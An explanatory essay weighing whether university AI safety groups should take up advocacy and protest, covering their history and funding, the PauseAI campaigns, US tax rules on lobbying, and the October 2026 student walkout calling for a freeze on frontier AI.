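# Should university AI safety groups engage in advocacy and protest?

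## What AI safety university groups do, and what advocacy would add

AI safety university groups are student-run organisations concerned with severe risks from advanced AI, such as people using powerful systems to cause mass harm or the systems escaping human control. Most run introductory courses and reading groups, help members start research projects and advise them on careers, hoping that some will go on to work on AI safety full time.

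Some organisers and campaigners now want the groups to take up advocacy as well, meaning organised attempts to change public opinion or policy, from newspaper articles to street protests. Others think the groups would lose their credibility, their funding and the talent they produce. The argument is hard to follow without knowing what the groups already do and which kinds of advocacy people have in mind.

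### Where the groups came from

The model grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. By 2022 the movement had more than 80 student groups, and some had begun running a reading course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) The researcher Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum in January 2021. Each week, students did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The course was easy to copy because it didn't need a professor to teach it.

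In 2022 an organiser published a proposal for more university AI safety groups, using Georgia Tech as one of the main examples. Between February and April, 33 students took the course there, and about 15 finished it planning to work in AI safety, though those plans may not have led to jobs. About 30 of the 33 had no earlier involvement with the local EA group, so the course reached people whom general EA recruiting had missed. The proposal's two goals for the groups were to interest students in AI safety work and to help them gain the skills for it. Persuading the public or the government was not a goal. The organiser knew of 16 groups with significant AI safety activities at the time, and about 30 by that November.

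The Harvard AI Safety Team announced itself the same year, three months after its founding. It had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering a career in the field. They met over dinner on Monday evenings and spent about half of each meeting silently reading research papers, which they then discussed. The founders deliberately focused the programme on research and limited general talk of existential risk (human extinction or permanent collapse). They thought research would build members' skills and give them legitimacy when they looked for technical jobs. Opponents of advocacy fear that it would damage the groups' legitimacy.

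A member's usual path has not changed much since. It begins with an introductory course of six to eight weeks, which need not be technical. A Yale group, YAIPI, runs a six-week course in AI policy that took in more than 40 students in one semester, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. Members then move on to a more advanced reading group or a project with other members. People drop out at this stage, and *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* concludes that the group's organisers should have made their project sprint a compulsory part of the course, announced at the start, instead of asking busy students for extra time halfway through. Those who stay apply to outside research programmes such as SPAR and MATS, which pair them with experienced mentors, and go on from there to jobs.

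The path from student to full-time work can be quick. In July 2026 Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, who had each founded a group, launched a project to seed new ones. According to their team's announcement, *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, it is not uncommon for top talent to go from "vaguely interested student" to a full-time post in six to twelve months. This claim describes the best cases and comes from people who were asking for help to start more groups.

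### What organisers agreed on in 2024

The fullest record of how organisers think about strategy dates from the summer of 2024, when people from 13 groups shared their opinions in three stages. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online to discuss what the groups were for and how they could learn from one another. Over the next two months, the conveners asked organisers at 11 universities for a retrospective of about two pages, and seven sent one. In August, around 15 organisers met at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run such groups, where they voted on 21 claims drawn mainly from the retrospectives and then discussed eight of them. The conveners estimated that there were about 70 groups worldwide, up from almost none a few years earlier.

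Some of the votes, which include a few halves:

| Claim | Agree | Disagree | Wanted to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Members should do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Groups should collaborate with a campus AI ethics club | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |
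| Research projects are a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| It is fine to hold socials jointly with the campus EA club | 3.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |

The first and last rows can be reconciled, though they look contradictory. Organisers wanted to be open about what their groups worry about, but most did not want to sound as if they expected the worst. This openness was a change from the 2022 proposal, which had suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. The "doomy" vote is harder to interpret. The claim links honesty to tone, so organisers who voted against it might have been rejecting the gloom, or the idea of telling a stranger at a club fair everything they believe. Either way, the vote matters for protest, because a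 campaign to halt AI development can hardly avoid saying how bad things could get.

None of the 21 claims concerned lobbying, protest, op-eds or open letters. The organisers came closest to these subjects in discussion, where some warned that associating with clubs known for a lack of rigour could harm a group's reputation, and that groups that overextend themselves could get bad press. Others thought that campus talks might widen the range of opinions people there regard as respectable. When asked in August 2024 what was worth arguing over, about 15 experienced organisers came up with reading lists, selectivity and free dinners. That doesn't mean they opposed advocacy, and the conveners presented the results as rough early guesses.

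The most recent worldwide figure, about 70 groups, is two years old, and the current number is probably higher. The seeding project's count covers only the United States, where 37 of the top 100 universities had a group in July 2026. Kairos, a nonprofit that funds and mentors many of the groups, reported in 2026 that its fellowship had grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, but one group can have several organisers.

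### From a consultation response to civil disobedience

"Advocacy" covers actions with very little in common, and the reasons for and against change from one to the next.

One of the mildest forms of advocacy is responding when a government body asks for written comments on a proposed rule. Students who have spent a semester on AI policy may have something useful to say, and few people will notice a poor comment. The main drawback is the time it takes organisers. An op-ed is more visible, but a named student normally signs it, so the main decision is whether the byline mentions the group.

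Signing an open letter ties the group to wording it may not have chosen and to the other signatories. Open letters can also have some influence. In 2025 PauseAI UK, a national branch of the protest movement described below, published one calling on Google DeepMind to uphold its safety commitments. Members of Parliament signed it, and several later spoke in a parliamentary debate that the campaigners had helped to organise. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is not known whether the letter caused the change.

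Getting a meeting with a legislator's staff may be easier than it sounds. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* describes a Pittsburgh coalition whose organiser expected to need at least fifteen member organisations before anyone would take it seriously. The first meeting with a legislative assistant showed that a much smaller coalition was credible enough. What students ask for in the meeting matters more. Explaining how AI companies test their models is close to teaching, but asking the office to support a particular bill is lobbying, and tax law and the terms of the students' grants may then apply.

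Endorsing a bill in the group's name requires someone to decide on behalf of all the members, who can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether the bill would help. The earlier steps mostly avoid this problem, and a reading group doesn't need a procedure for it. The endorsement also stays on record after the students who wanted it have graduated.

A group that holds a rally loses much of its control over the message, because onlookers and journalists will judge the group by the most striking placard in the crowd. The target also matters, because if the group protests outside an AI company, some of its members may hope to do safety research there.

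Civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and on purpose, adds a risk of arrest or university discipline for individual students. It also brings a group closer to organisations whose conduct it cannot vouch for. Stop AI, an American group that uses direct action, had to denounce one of its senior members in late 2025. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports the group's statement that he had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Stop AI said it had warned the authorities and AI companies, and OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both Stop AI and the more moderate PauseAI faced questions when someone attacked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2026.

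Someone could therefore consistently support every step up to the meeting with a legislator and oppose every step after it. Two people arguing about whether student groups should "do advocacy" may be picturing different steps.

It also matters whether students act as individuals or as a group. A student who joins a protest on her own does not commit the group she runs. Kairos noted that people in its programmes had become much more involved in politics, for example by canvassing for candidates who care about AI safety. But leaders are harder to separate from their groups than other members are. The seeding team described becoming "the AI safety person" on campus as one of the downsides of founding a group, and someone known that way cannot easily set the role aside. A group can also forward an invitation to a protest, or give a campaigner twenty minutes at a meeting, without endorsing anything.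 Organisers probably face these intermediate decisions most often, because they are what the campaigns ask for.

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Two campaigns with nearly the same name are the most likely to ask university groups to take part in advocacy. Both want to pause the development of more powerful frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) until agreed safety conditions are met.

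Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, the international group, in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* page also lists demonstrations in thirteen countries in May 2024 and, in June 2025, what was then its biggest protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI (2026) describes itself as a federation. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country, and needs approval from the national chapter's lead or PauseAI's organising director before it can use the movement's resources. A chapter has a core team and has shown that it can sustain a campaign, so it gets more support and bears more responsibility for the movement's reputation. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reported 15 national chapters, with more on the way. Unlike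 informal local communities, chapters have activity targets. In its guidance for national groups, PauseAI asks each chapter to aim for at least 20 petition signatures and one campaign action a month, and a public protest or picket every quarter.

PauseAI US is a separate nonprofit founded by Holly Elmore, its executive director. It divides its work into media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and trains local leaders to hold events, collect petitions and set up meetings between constituents and their representatives.

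People often confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. *Best way to start a local group* is a post by a PauseAI volunteer who applied to start a chapter and only afterwards realised that the application had gone to PauseAI US. The confusion became a liability in 2026, when PauseAI's chief executive withdrew support from PauseAI US's leadership in an email that a volunteer posted as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The chief executive's reason was that campaigners should condemn harmful actions without attacking people's character. Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks that working for an AI company is wrong and that being polite about it excuses the people who do it. Many commenters thought PauseAI's rule went too far, but one had hesitated to join PauseAI's British branch because they believed the whole movement endorsed Elmore's approach. This is one person's account, but it shows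 how one organisation's reputation can affect others that share its name. A student group whose members are applying for safety jobs at AI companies would have more to lose from this than most groups.

Both campaigns look for recruits on campus. PauseAI advises national groups to find people in EA and AI safety circles and to set up tables at student group fairs. Its guide for local organisers puts AI safety groups first in a list of organisations to approach, and suggests asking them to share information with their members or host a speaker. PauseAI also supplies a sample email for professors to pass on to their classes. It mentions "AI policy", educational events and writing to elected officials, but not a moratorium or protest, although the same guide recommends both. The sample email for climate groups, by contrast, states the demand for an international moratorium in its opening lines.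 A student who answered the professor's email might assume the local chapter was much like the university's AI safety group. PauseAI US has invited undergraduates with a few months of campus organising experience to lead local groups, and has offered a volunteer internship timed to fit the summer break.

Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appears to have a formal programme of university chapters, and there is no documented case of a named campus chapter of either. PauseAI organises by country and city, and PauseAI US trains leaders to work in their own cities. For now, students who want to campaign for a pause with either organisation do so mainly through off-campus groups, while university AI safety groups continue their reading.

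## The case for keeping to research and education

People who want university AI safety groups to keep to research and education mostly argue from what the groups already do well, which is turning students into researchers and policy staff. A few organisers do this work in their spare hours on small budgets. Campaigning would take some of those hours, and it might also lose the groups the goodwill and money they depend on.

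### Talent and organisers' time

Chin and Rodskog cited a 2023 survey in their call for new groups. In it, people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as a career influence more often than anything else. The survey is almost certainly the one in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Her team ran the survey in 2020 and again in 2023, partly to find out what its own grants had achieved.

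The 2023 round had 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and some promising early-career people. Bergal's team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any answers. A quarter of respondents (82 people) listed a university group. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours came second with 20%, and EA conferences third with 12%.

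Many people in the field remember a university group as important, but we can't tell from these answers how many would have found the field anyway, which is hard for anyone to judge about their own life. The figures also leave out students who came to a few meetings and lost interest, because the respondents had already entered the field or seemed likely to. "University group" also covered more than AI safety groups. Most AI safety groups were very new in 2023, so many of the 82 were probably thinking of an EA group.

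Bergal also collected individual stories, some of which involve AI safety groups. One student joined the Harvard AI Safety Team's reading group, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats, applied to MATS and then took time off university to work at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Another directed the Harvard group and later joined OpenAI. Bergal picked people whose work she thinks is important, so their stories show how group members can go on to such work, but not how often they do.

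In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, the founders of the University of British Columbia (UBC) group published figures on more ordinary participants. Before their first academic year, they wrote down that they hoped to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, have good conversations every week and be visible on campus. Within two years, they wanted at least four people to be working in AI safety because of the group, and at least 15 to be taking the idea more seriously.

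The group attracted far more interest than its founders had expected. In the first year about 50 people took part in its programmes, more than 150 joined its Slack workspace, and the organising team grew to 12. The founders' goal was for four people to work in AI safety *because of* the group. They know of about seven former participants who now work in the field, but they guess only that they influenced some of them.

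They also measured whether their introductory course changed people's plans. At the first and last sessions, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69, while the median stayed at 3.5. But 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second. If the six missing people had started with an average of about 2.7, their absence alone would explain the rise. One founder had expected strong arguments about AI risk to redirect many careers, but concluded that the effect was probably modest. Two people came to a small hackathon the group held to get members started on projects.

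In 2026, Kairos identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through its programmes, which include SPAR and a fellowship for group organisers. It also estimated that its most promising participants now need five to nine months to start having an impact, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. An organiser commenting under *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* thought that a very junior student at the University of Chicago would still need three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. Both estimates could be right, because Kairos was describing perhaps the top 30% of its organisers and the top 10% of people in SPAR.

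The groups probably produce talent, though nobody knows how much of it would have emerged without them. If they do, advocacy takes time away from that work, because the same few students do everything. UBC's organisers had more good ideas than time to carry them out. A guide for organisers, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), says that the most impactful careers to come out of the groups have often been the organisers' own, so organisers should not give up research time to do more organising. One commenter on the guide regretted much of the time they had spent starting a club at college, because it had kept them from building skills for direct work.

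But that regret is a reason to do less organising of any kind, and the groups' existing activities can also take a lot of time. UBC's weekly policy reading group took two to four hours to prepare and drew about five people. Spending those hours helping five members write to a legislator would not obviously be a waste.

The UBC figures also suggest that most participants will never work in AI safety. About 50 people joined the programmes, and about seven now have jobs in the field. More will follow, but the founders attributed the low number partly to scarce openings and heavy competition. Participants who don't enter the field can still vote, write letters and go to meetings without costing it any researchers. The talent argument is therefore much stronger against organisers spending time on campaigns than against members doing so.

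A commenter on Kairos's announcement raised a more basic doubt about whether training more safety researchers helps at all. Suppose AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make the models more capable. If safety researchers are in short supply, training more of them could let the companies move faster. Someone who runs a university group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about AI going well, and that its programmes also lead to policy work. The commenter wanted more, such as a serious effort to get people to leave jobs where they make things worse. Neither had data, but if the commenter is right, and politics is what holds safety back, the talent argument is much weaker.

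### What a public stance might cost

Opponents of campaigning also worry about the groups' reputations. The *Short Timelines* guide covers this worry in the most detail, though it is a guide to doing advocacy carefully. Its author, whom commenters call Josh, gathered most of the ideas at a January 2025 workshop for organisers in Berkeley.

The guide begins with its author's view that AI might be able to do almost any remote job within a few years, which would make human safety researchers largely obsolete. It therefore recommends that groups concentrate on people who could contribute within two or three years, by approaching graduate students and professors, running selective courses for people who already have strong skills, and keeping gatherings small. Technical students who couldn't contribute to research in time might do better in governance, where there is less to learn before reaching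 the frontier. The author also wanted organisers to write everything down for their successors, and expected students to become more distressed as AI advanced, so that emotional support could become a group's most important function.

Some of this is already close to politics. The author recommends answering government requests for comment, and treating each answer as a research project on one to three narrow questions, perhaps supervised by a professor. One reason given for keeping a group running is that it might be useful for advocacy later.

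The author thinks the main danger is that AI safety will become "left-coded", or seen as a left-wing cause. A survey found that effective altruists and alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems behave as intended) lean left, and most universities do too. Student campaigns could strengthen the association, and conservative policymakers might then be less willing to regulate AI. This objection is stronger for more successful campaigns, since a rally that nobody notices won't change how people see the issue. The author acknowledges that universities helped build the environmental and civil rights movements, and asks advocates to present AI safety as nonpartisan rather than stop campaigning.

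A group can drift leftwards even if it doesn't campaign. The founders of UBC's group attributed their high turnout partly to a socially liberal campus where many students care about bias and discrimination. They welcomed those concerns, then found that most members wanted to discuss present-day harms and only a minority were worried about extinction. If the group had voted on a public position, it might have endorsed something quite different from what its founders intended.

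There is less evidence that advocacy would put off professors and recruits. The guide gives no example of this happening, but it is plausible. UBC's organisers found that department newsletters worked better than any other form of outreach, and these depend on the department's willingness to carry the notice. Someone who happily forwards an invitation to a reading course may hesitate if the same club picketed a company the week before, especially if that company funds research in the department.

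Public statements can also strengthen a group's ties with professors. According to the guide, AI safety groups have helped get professors to sign an open letter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The guide suggests more of this, along with well-researched opinion pieces, first in university publications and later in bigger ones. Since a major newspaper is unlikely to print an unknown student, it suggests ghostwriting for a prominent professor. This advice is at odds with the guide's own concern about credibility, because if a reporter found out that a student group had written a professor's op-ed, both would look worse than if the student had signed it.

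The author would consider a protest in any of three situations:

- A different campus group, and not a "crazy" one, is already planning a protest about AI.
- There has been a severe warning shot, such as a rogue AI causing a global pandemic but failing to overpower humanity.
- A well-respected organisation is coordinating a national or international protest, which students might hear about from Kairos or the Center for AI Safety.

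Even then, the students should have clear policy objectives, be professional and non-violent, and talk to the wider AI safety community first.

An AI-caused pandemic is a far harder condition to meet than another club announcing a protest, which could happen next week. Joining that protest would also leave the other club in control of the message. The guide consistently discourages a group from starting a protest alone, and it is a misreading to cite it as an argument against all student protest.

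The author also tells organisers to contact Kairos's leadership before doing anything that could damage the AI safety community's credibility. When the guide came out, Kairos mainly mentored and advised the groups, but within months it was also funding most of them.

### What the money allows

The guide's section on advocacy opens with a warning that groups funded by Open Philanthropy may not engage in political or lobbying activities. Open Philanthropy's public documents don't settle whether this was true. *University group funding*, the programme's web page in 2025, described typical requests of $2,000 to $10,000 a year for things like food, rooms and publicity, and contained no rule about lobbying. The application form, also titled *University Group Funding*, didn't have one either. Any ban would have been in the agreements that grantees signed, where the guide's author told readers to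 look.

Those terms matter less now, because Open Philanthropy closed the programme on 22 July 2025 and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos. It said that it preferred to move small grants elsewhere when it could, and that organisers would benefit from more active support than it had given them. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which gives each group $500 to start with and then longer-term funding based on a budget that the students draft with their mentors.

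The students no longer receive most of this money themselves. Few groups are legal entities, so Kairos uses a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that takes a project under its own legal status. The sponsor is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes as a US public charity that helps university research groups. Students pay with a card that has a spending cap. Groups that are legal entities receive grants instead.

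In 2026 the original funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $50 million over two years to Kairos. The money covers all of Kairos's work, including a new team for university groups. Coefficient Giving now refers AI safety groups to Kairos, so a group that fell out with Kairos over a protest would have trouble getting money directly from Coefficient Giving.

Neither Kairos nor BERI seems to have published a rule on lobbying by student groups. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, the form for experienced organisers seeking money for spring 2026, lists activities the funding might support, including speakers, reading groups, food and computing. Campaigning isn't on the list, but the form has a box for "other" and nothing on it forbids campaigning. Organisers who want to know whether it's allowed have to ask, and should probably get the answer in writing.

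US tax law applies whatever Kairos decides, because BERI is a charity. Alliance for Justice's *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025), a fact sheet for charities, explains that a public charity may lobby, which for tax purposes means trying to influence legislation, within limits. The charity can choose between two tests. One requires lobbying to be an insubstantial part of its activities, which leaves a lot open to interpretation. The other, the 501(h) expenditure test, sets a dollar limit based on its annual spending and is generally more generous. Since this test counts money, students who visit a legislator's office unpaid would use very little of the limit, though their train fares could count.

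A sponsor still has reason to be nervous. Under the most comprehensive kind of fiscal sponsorship, a project's lobbying counts as the sponsor's own. If BERI uses this kind, all its student groups share one lobbying limit, and BERI has to keep track of what each group does. It might reasonably tell them not to lobby even though the law would let them.

Charities have no legal allowance for election campaigning and may not support or oppose a candidate for public office. The Tinker Foundation, an American grantmaker, warns its grantees that the ban on using its money for this also covers elections abroad, so a group outside the United States shouldn't assume that it is exempt. Ashgro, another fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, rules out campaigning for a congressional candidate, even one who intends to push for AI safety measures.

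Some political activities don't count as lobbying in the first place. Mott Foundation's *Lobbying Guidelines* list exceptions for nonpartisan research and for technical advice that a government body has requested in writing. Applied to what a student group might do in its own name, the tax rules work out roughly as follows:

| Activity | Treatment under US tax rules |
|---|---|
| Commenting on an agency's proposed regulation | Not lobbying, since it isn't about legislation |
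| Publishing an analysis of a bill | Not lobbying if it presents the facts fully and fairly, reaches a wide audience and has no direct call to action |
| Advising a legislative committee | Not lobbying if the committee asked in writing and every member can see the advice |
| Asking a legislator to vote for a bill | Lobbying, which counts towards the limit |
| Campaigning on a ballot measure | Lobbying, which counts towards the limit |
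| Protesting against a company without mentioning legislation | Not lobbying |
| Canvassing for a candidate | Forbidden |

The tax rules therefore restrict a picket outside an AI company less than a polite meeting in which students ask for a vote on a bill. People who worry about the groups' reputations would probably be more concerned about the picket.

Private foundations, unlike public charities, may not earmark grants for lobbying. But Alliance for Justice's *Grants and Lobbying* (2024) points out that they don't have to forbid the charities they fund from lobbying. Rockefeller Foundation's *Project Grant Rule Guidance* (2024) likewise allows a foundation to support a charity's project that includes some lobbying, provided that it structures the grant properly. A funder that bans all lobbying may therefore be going further than the law requires. However, these permissions cover grants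 to charities, so a funder that pays students directly, as Open Philanthropy often did, may have good reason to be stricter.

The money argument therefore gives groups a good reason to stay out of elections and to check with their sponsor before lobbying. It is a weak argument against most other advocacy, unless Kairos or BERI sets stricter terms than the law does. It also says little against what students do as individuals, because the tax rules restrict charities and the use of their money. A student can canvass for a candidate if she pays her own bus fare and doesn't use the group's name. She would run into trouble if she recruited other canvassers through the group's mailing list or bought them lunch with the sponsor's card.

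## The case for advocacy and protest

People who want students to campaign usually begin with AI policy. They argue that safety research won't protect anyone unless governments make AI companies act on it, that governments won't do that without public pressure, and that very few people are organising it. They then point out that students are voters, that many of them worry about AI, and that some can explain how it works. Someone could agree with all of this and still think a university group is the wrong organisation to campaign.

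### Why a good briefing may change nothing

PauseAI made its fullest case for public pressure in June 2026, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (Da Rui and Fournes, 2026). Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who more or less believes an expert's briefing on the risks of AI but does nothing. Her voters never write to her about AI, and acting would mean fighting an industry her own government is courting. At PauseAI's Brussels conference that February, the MEP Saskia Bricmont similarly agreed with the campaigners but asked for more public support.

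On this view, an international pause needs five things: visible public demand, agreement among experts and other influential people, enough willing governments, a worked-out technical framework, and campaigners ready to act when an event suddenly makes AI an urgent issue. PauseAI works on public demand, governments' willingness and readiness for a crisis, and leaves most of the drafting and briefing to policy organisations.

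A letter from a constituent doesn't have to be well argued, because experts make the argument and the letters show a politician how many people care enough to write. Da Rui and Fournes draw here on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

Readers of the post raised some good objections. One pointed out that a sudden American executive ban involving Anthropic's Fable model came without a mass movement demanding it. PauseAI conceded that governments sometimes act without organised public support, but replied that another leader can reverse such a decision just as suddenly. Another reader liked the strategy but hadn't donated, because PauseAI doesn't operate in the United States or China, where companies build most frontier AI. This reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started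 with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is even roughly right, American students have more reason to campaign than most of PauseAI's volunteers.

### Too few advocates

The Center for AI Policy was an American organisation that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. It held just over 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and closed in 2025 after running out of money. In a post about the closure, a former staff member argued that AI safety has far too few advocates. AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and the author thought the ratio was closer to five to one. Less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. More than ten programmes trained researchers, but no fellowship prepared people to go straight into advocacy. The average congressional staffer might have 20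 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a policy paper is unlikely to reach staffers unless somebody brings it to them.

These numbers show that advocacy is scarce, but not that it works. The author said that nobody really knows whether the Center made much difference. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, but its main work was building relationships that might have helped later. People who knew the funders blamed the Center's money troubles mostly on its own mistakes, especially hiring too fast and lacking technical expertise. The author came to give those mistakes more weight. The figures also predate 2026, when more people began campaigning about AI.

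Beginners can apparently get meetings with politicians, at least in Australia. A maths teacher with no political connections began contacting politicians in early 2025 and found some willing to meet him. Another PauseAI volunteer spent about six hours on a first email and then, by their own account, did badly in the meeting. The politician's staffer said no constituent had raised AI before. In Tasmania, a single letter led to an offer of a meeting. American students may find it harder, since a member of the US House represents roughly four times as many people as an Australian MP.

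### What students would add

A maths teacher or an IT worker can write to a politician without a university group, so the case for involving students has to depend on something students have that other volunteers don't.

Being a constituent isn't enough, because every adult citizen is one. It also applies to fewer members of university groups than it might seem. Many graduate students in technical subjects come from abroad and can't vote, and they may have more to lose from an arrest at a protest. Other members may be registered to vote in their parents' district, where they can still ask for a meeting.

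Students' technical knowledge is a more promising basis for advocacy. In 2026 PauseAI US held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where volunteers learned to lobby, met congressional staff and protested in front of the Capitol. A participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, wrote afterwards that their favourite meetings paired someone who understood AI with someone who knew policy. In one, a machine learning engineer explained the technology while the participant handled the politics. A student who has spent a year on AI safety research could fill the engineer's role.

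The volunteers at PauseCon were to ask legislators for a global treaty halting frontier AI development and a public statement about the risk of extinction. As a more moderate option, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. The participant thought the meetings went fairly well but admitted that this is hard to judge, since staffers are polite to everybody. The protest attracted little attention from outsiders, and the participant thought its main benefit was giving the volunteers a sense of belonging.

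Friendships within university groups are also useful to a campaign. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the campaign that brought mostly student volunteers to Mississippi in 1964 to register Black voters. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know others who were going and to have organised before. Members of a university AI safety group know and trust one another, and its leaders have organising experience, so it would be a very good place to recruit for a protest. These friendships are also a reason for caution, because some members might join for their friends' sake without agreeing with the demand.

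### Demonstrations for Congress

The Center for AI Policy had already tried putting students' technical skills to political use. Its student network had more than 150 students in 25 member organisations, according to the Center's *Policy Advocacy Network*. The members were student-led AI safety organisations at universities as different as MIT, Brigham Young and the University of Central Florida.

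Each team of students built an interactive demonstration of something advanced AI could do, or of a way it could fail or be misused, and showed it to legislators, their staff and other policymakers. This suits an audience with half an hour a year for the subject, because a staffer can watch a system do something worrying instead of reading that it might. At AI Demo Day, teams from across the country presented their work to congressional staff and Representative Bill Foster. Foster later came to other AI safety events, and the Center's former staff member thought the demonstrations had probably made him a little more interested. But Foster is a physicist, so he may have been easier to interest than most of his colleagues.

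The network is the best evidence that AI safety groups will take part in advocacy when it suits them. The 25 groups that took part were a large share of the roughly 70 worldwide in 2024. The work was also similar to what the groups already did, since a demonstration is a research project presented to a different audience. About six students per organisation took part, so it was probably a side project rather than the group's main activity.

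Joining still had political implications. The Center wanted the government to license advanced AI, and it endorsed two candidates for Congress, which a charity may not do. Even if a group presented a neutral demonstration, its university's name could appear on the Center's website.

It isn't known whether any demonstration changed a legislator's position, or what the students did afterwards. No other organisation seems to have taken over the network when the Center closed. The students depended on the Center's staff for introductions in Washington. PauseCon participants similarly relied on the organising director of PauseAI US, who arranged meetings for at least sixty people. The participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought getting a meeting was one of the hardest steps. Groups that want to lobby regularly would have to learn to arrange meetings themselves or find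 an organisation that will last.

Young people have lobbied with some success without going through AI safety groups. Encode, a youth advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, according to a commentary on Encode's *In the news* page. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### The walkout of 20 October 2026

In autumn 2026, students on campuses across the United States protested about AI, and university AI safety groups had no visible part in the protests. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched only that August, organised them. Its founders were climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The protesters demanded a "freeze" on frontier AI so that the public and Congress could decide on rules.

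By then, a slowdown was no longer a fringe idea. Athol Daily News' *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026) noted that the leaders of three major AI companies had agreed in September that frontier development should slow down. Irreplaceable quoted two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, on its sign-up page. A freeze goes further than a slowdown, but a student who called for a freeze in October was much less isolated than she would have been a year earlier.

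Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 22 partners. A few, such as Stop the AI Race, campaign mainly about AI, but most, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch, work mainly on other issues. A few days before the walkout, the page listed 19 campuses and three community events, all with details still to come.

The organisers later counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states, including 10 campuses in Boston. Reporters saw small crowds:

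- **Boston:** Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) had reported beforehand that organisers expected students from seven institutions, including MIT and Harvard. On the day, dozens of people gathered at the State House.
- **San Francisco:** About two dozen protesters stood outside OpenAI's office.
- **New York:** Dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, and others did at Fordham, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026).

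There is no reliable national total. If the other events were about the same size, one or two thousand people took part across the country, but reporters may have gone to the larger events, which would make this estimate too high. Holding events in that many places was an achievement for an organisation two months old, though the protest was small by the standards of American student movements.

No university AI safety group is listed as a partner, and none is known to have taken part in its own name. Four of the campuses on Irreplaceable's list had also belonged to the Center's student network: MIT, Brown, Boston University and Wisconsin–Madison. Members of the groups on those campuses may well have walked out as individuals, but the groups could easily have signed up as hosts if they had wanted to be seen taking part.

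They were absent even though the walkout nearly met the conditions in the *Short Timelines* guide, under which a group could consider joining a protest that another reasonable campus group was already planning. The guide also warned against letting AI safety become a left-wing cause, and the organisers might have had doubts about the walkout on that point. Irreplaceable's partners are mostly progressive organisations, including one called Schools Drop ICE, and Irreplaceable collects donations through ActBlue, a platform that Democrats and progressive groups use. Conservative students who were afraid of AI would have had reason to feel that this protest wasn't for them.

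### Other people's grievances

The speeches and signs on 20 October were mostly about issues other than extinction. In Boston, the president of the state's largest teachers' union asked for "schools, not screens". A sign in San Francisco called for water for people instead of data centres. The students whom News 12 interviewed worried about entry-level jobs, classmates who could no longer write an essay, and a dangerous technology going unregulated. Irreplaceable wants to prevent AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, but lists this goal third, after giving the public a say in how companies use AI and a stake in the economy it creates.

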